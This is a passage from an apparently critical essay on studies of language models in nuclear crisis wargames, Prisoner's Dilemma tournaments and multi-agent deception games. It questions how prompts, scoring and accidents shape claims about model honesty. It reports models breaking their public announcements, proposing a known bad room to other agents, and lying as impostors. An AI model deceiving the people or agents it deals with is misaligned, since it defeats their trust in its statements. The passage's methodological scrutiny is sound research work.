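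The models' descriptions of themselves have the same problem. Claude wrote that its "intellectual approach" might make it overconfident, which Payne treats as self-awareness, but the briefing for that role described the leader as having an "intellectual approach to strategy". The other leader's briefing called him unpredictable and gave his decision style as "intuitive with bravado", a phrase Gemini repeated when it described itself. According to Payne's footnote, one of the passages he offers as an example of Gemini's cultivated unpredictability was written by Claude when it was playing the unpredictable leader. Payne replies that the models played both roles and that their styles persisted, but he gives no figures for each model by role.

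The prompt also encouraged the models to see deception. It listed an opponent's largest departures from its signals under "significant past deceptions", even though such a departure could be an accident that only the affected player knew about. Payne criticises the models for attributing accidents to their opponents' character, but in these cases the prompt had already labelled them as deceptions.

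Some of the vocabulary may come from training. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, a response to the study, Panda and Reddie (2026) point out that published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on de-escalation. A model trained on that writing is likely to discuss credibility fluently.

Neither the main text nor the appendices describe a version of the game without the phases, so the study can't show how the fields affected play. Asking about credibility every turn might make a model give more weight to its reputation. The consistency statement might also affect play, because it requires one kind of justification for restraint and another for escalation. Requesting a forecast can also change play by itself, as it did for Falcon 3 3B in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Measuring such effects here would require comparing how the models play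 the same scenarios with the phases, with free-form reasoning, and with no written reasoning.

Other wording in the prompt could matter too. In *Shall we play a game?*, a Hacker News thread started by nick238, a commenter quoted a complaint about Payne's published code, whose prompt includes the statement that nuclear options "could be important strategic tools when vital interests are at stake". A model that used nuclear weapons after reading this may have been following a hint.

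### How good were the forecasts?

In his main text, Payne reports forecast errors of 85, 97 and 149 points for the games without a deadline, but in his appendix he labels the same figures as covering the whole tournament. The figures come from about 650 forecasts, which supports the appendix. Two players would make 658 forecasts over the tournament's 329 turns, but only about 390 over the roughly 194 turns played without a deadline.

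An error in ladder points is hard to interpret because the steps are uneven. Predicting that the opponent will recall its ambassador (10) when it starts an all-out conventional war (100) is an error of 90 points, while predicting a strategic nuclear threat (850) when it issues a final nuclear warning (950) is an error of 100. Payne also gives no simple baseline, such as the error from always predicting that the opponent will repeat its last action, even though the prompt showed the opponent's recent actions.

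The models also faced different opponents. GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted 40 turns, and neither side went above 125 points. About 80 of GPT-5.2's roughly 280 forecasts came from that game. Predicting such an unusually steady opponent probably lowered its average error.

The direction of the errors is more informative. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents by 43 points on average, Gemini overestimated them by 55, and Claude had almost no bias. The template did not determine this difference. Payne attributes GPT-5.2's restraint to a trained preference for avoiding escalation, partly because the model often held back while writing that its position was getting worse. Its low forecasts suggest another explanation, since a player that expects its opponent to hold back has less reason to escalate, whatever it prefers. Giving GPT-5.2 higher forecasts and checking whether it escalated more would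 help separate the two explanations.

The most striking failures came in three games with deadlines, all against GPT-5.2.

| Forecaster and scenario | What it wrote about GPT-5.2 | Forecast | GPT-5.2's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, territorial standoff | Desperation might override its limits on nuclear use | Nuclear demonstration (250) | Strategic nuclear threat (850) |
| Gemini, fear of a first strike | Its false alarms might hide a real strategic strike | Nuclear threat (350) | Final nuclear warning (950) |
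| Gemini, survival of the regime | It would avoid nuclear weapons out of fear | All-out conventional war (100) | Expanded nuclear campaign (725) |

The study lists GPT-5.2's last two actions as strategic nuclear war, but accidents raised them to that level. Even compared with the actions GPT-5.2 chose, the forecasts were very poor, each missing by about 600 points.

In the first two games, the forecaster named the danger and still predicted something milder. Payne says Gemini saw the danger but could not integrate it into its forecast. But the forecast field takes a single action, so if Claude thought an extreme threat had a 30% chance and a nuclear demonstration a 70% chance, it should mention the threat and forecast the demonstration. Payne also selected these passages knowing what happened next. To tell whether the models handled warnings badly, we would need to know how often they named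 a danger that never came.

### From a broken signal to an intention

We can observe a gap between what a model signals and what it does, but we can only infer whether it meant to deceive, and in this study that inference rests mostly on the model's private rationale. Panda and Reddie accept that such games can teach us about models, but argue that the models' opacity makes it difficult to tell why they behave as they do.

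The timing of the signals complicates the case for deception. According to Payne's appendix, neither side saw the other's signal before choosing its own action. The signal appeared on the following turn, next to the action the opponent had taken. A false signal therefore couldn't hide the move it accompanied, although it could affect the other side's expectations about later moves. Elsewhere, Payne describes signals as a way to communicate within the turn, which conflicts with this account.

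The ladder's uneven spacing also affects the measure of honesty. An action counts as matching the signal if the two are within 50 points of each other, so a model that announces artillery exchanges (60) and then launches an all-out conventional war (100) is counted as honest. From a nuclear demonstration (250) upwards, the steps are so far apart that only the announced action counts as a match. Claude matched its signals in 84% of actions below 200 points, but in only 27% of those from 200 to 500 and 40% of those above. Part of this difference comes from the spacing, and part from grouping turns by the level of the action, since a low action can hardly exceed its signal by much.

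Some gaps are too large for this explanation. In one turn, Claude signalled nuclear posturing (175) and chose a strategic nuclear threat (850). Payne quotes its rationale as an explicit acknowledgement of a deceptive strategy. The reason given in the quoted passage for escalating well above the "predicted opponent action" is that Claude's position is catastrophic. That answers the consistency statement's question about the forecast, but the passage doesn't mention the signal or any wish to mislead.

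GPT-5.2's expanded nuclear campaign, the last case in the table above, is an even weaker example of deception. GPT-5.2 signalled and chose 725, and an accident raised the action to 1,000. Payne lists a signal of 725 and an action of 1,000, and says that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for not following through. The choice of 725 over 1,000 is evidence of some restraint. GPT-5.2 also described the strikes as strictly limited to military targets, but the simulation offered no choice of targets beyond the listed actions, so it gave up no options by saying this.

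A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises the study for including accidents, which could only escalate, when comparing the models. The published percentages imply that about 105 actions went above their signals, but Payne doesn't say whether these include any of the 46 accidents. If they do, as his record of GPT-5.2's action suggests, accidents could account for more than two fifths of these apparent deceptions.

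A plan written before the signal would be better evidence of intent than a rationale written after the action. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five models play six kinds of game. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. The researchers counted a broken announcement as premeditated if the plan named a different action from the one announced.

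In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements, nearly always as it had planned. In a game where one player has to volunteer for the group, it broke 29.2%, and only 4.5% of those breaks were planned. Both games used the same template, so the template alone cannot explain the high rate in the first.

It may still have contributed. The planning prompt has separate questions about what the model will do and what it will say, which suggests that the two might differ. The final prompt repeats the plan, which may make the model more likely to follow it. Shi and colleagues call the result self-reported premeditation because the plan is generated text.

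Their restaurant game also shows why a broken announcement need not be selfish. Each diner earns 3 points if all five order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but any individual does better by ordering the expensive dish. Llama 4 Maverick's groups broke 98.4% of their announcements by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, and they averaged 2.99 points. GPT-5.2's groups broke almost the same share by doing the opposite, and they always ended up with 2 points each.

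### Judging deception without private thoughts

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by controlling what a player knows. In a game from *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four agents choose among four rooms. Three contain food, which is worth more to an agent that doesn't have to share it, and an agent that enters the fourth loses a point. The prompt tells only one agent which room to avoid. If that agent recommends the bad room to another, the researchers know, without reading its thoughts, that it had been told to avoid that room.

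Each agent also fills in a private-thoughts field. The researchers don't score it because the text is prompted and the model has information that it is being recorded. Filling it in may still affect how the agents play. Three other models label the public messages without being told who was informed, and a program compares the labels with the facts of the game.

By this method, the informed agent acted deceptively in 73% of runs, ranging from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Casey and colleagues define deception broadly enough to include saying nothing. Grok 4.6 mostly withheld the information, while Claude Opus 5 proposed the bad room to another agent in 90% of its runs. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models when the prompt told everyone that one player knew the bad room, so a high rate in the original game is weak evidence of a fixed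 trait.

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), a prediction-market study, also compares public comments with private information that the researchers know. A judge model rates each comment as truthful, withholding or lying. The study also treats the greater length of private comments (an average of 83.5 words, compared with 40 for public ones) as a sign that agents hoard information. This is weaker evidence, because a model could write more in private just to work something out.

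Silence is especially hard to interpret. *Age of LLM* (2026), a benchmark based on a strategy game, classes messages that hide a weapon or an attack as deceptive, but acknowledges that a model may say nothing just because it skipped an optional message.

The rules of hidden-role games call for deception. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, studied Among Us, in which impostors must hide among the crew. Deceptive language increased as players voted more people out, and outright falsehoods tended to accompany losses. The researchers interpret this as defensive behaviour. A model that lies as an impostor is playing its role, so its lies are weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

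### Do the personalities carry over?

Payne sees parallels between the crisis personalities and an earlier study of the Prisoner's Dilemma, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025). Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments and collected 31,949 decisions, each with a written rationale. They gave the models the payoffs, the history of play and the chance that the match would end after each round, then asked for reasoning followed by a move. The prompt had no field for the opponent's intent.

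A rationale that discusses the opponent's strategy is therefore better evidence of unprompted reasoning than a rationale from the crisis simulation. Two models coded a 10% sample of rationales for whether each one mentioned how long the match might last and whether it guessed the opponent's type. They agreed well (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement), which shows that the coding was reliable but not that the reasoning affected the moves.

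Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the reasoning was "instrumental" to the decisions. They say that the models could not have relied on memorised answers in such unfamiliar tournaments, and that the reasoning affected the models' choices in different ways. But the prompt included the match's history and its chance of ending, and both could have influenced the rationale and the move separately. The researchers did not alter any rationales to see whether the moves changed.

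One of its examples shows how a model can misread an opponent while giving a plausible rationale. In the fourth round of a match, Gemini noted that its opponent had defected twice and cooperated once, judged it likely to defect again, and defected. The opponent was playing a generous version of tit-for-tat, so its two defections must have been replies to Gemini's defections in the first two rounds. In its rationale, Gemini treated this retaliation as a sign of what the opponent was like.

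The evidence for distinct playing styles doesn't depend on the rationales. Payne and Alloui-Cros calculated how often each model cooperated after each possible result of the previous round, and compared cooperation across tournaments. When a match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 2.2% of the time and GPT-4o mini 95.7%, although they ran each condition only once.

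The parallels with the crisis simulation are limited. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating when matches became very short, while GPT-5.2 changed its play more than any other model under a deadline. Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving model in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while Claude Sonnet 4 was hawkish in the nuclear crises. The two studies used different games and different generations of each company's models. Testing whether a personality is stable would require the same model to play both games, with the leaders' briefings swapped or removed.
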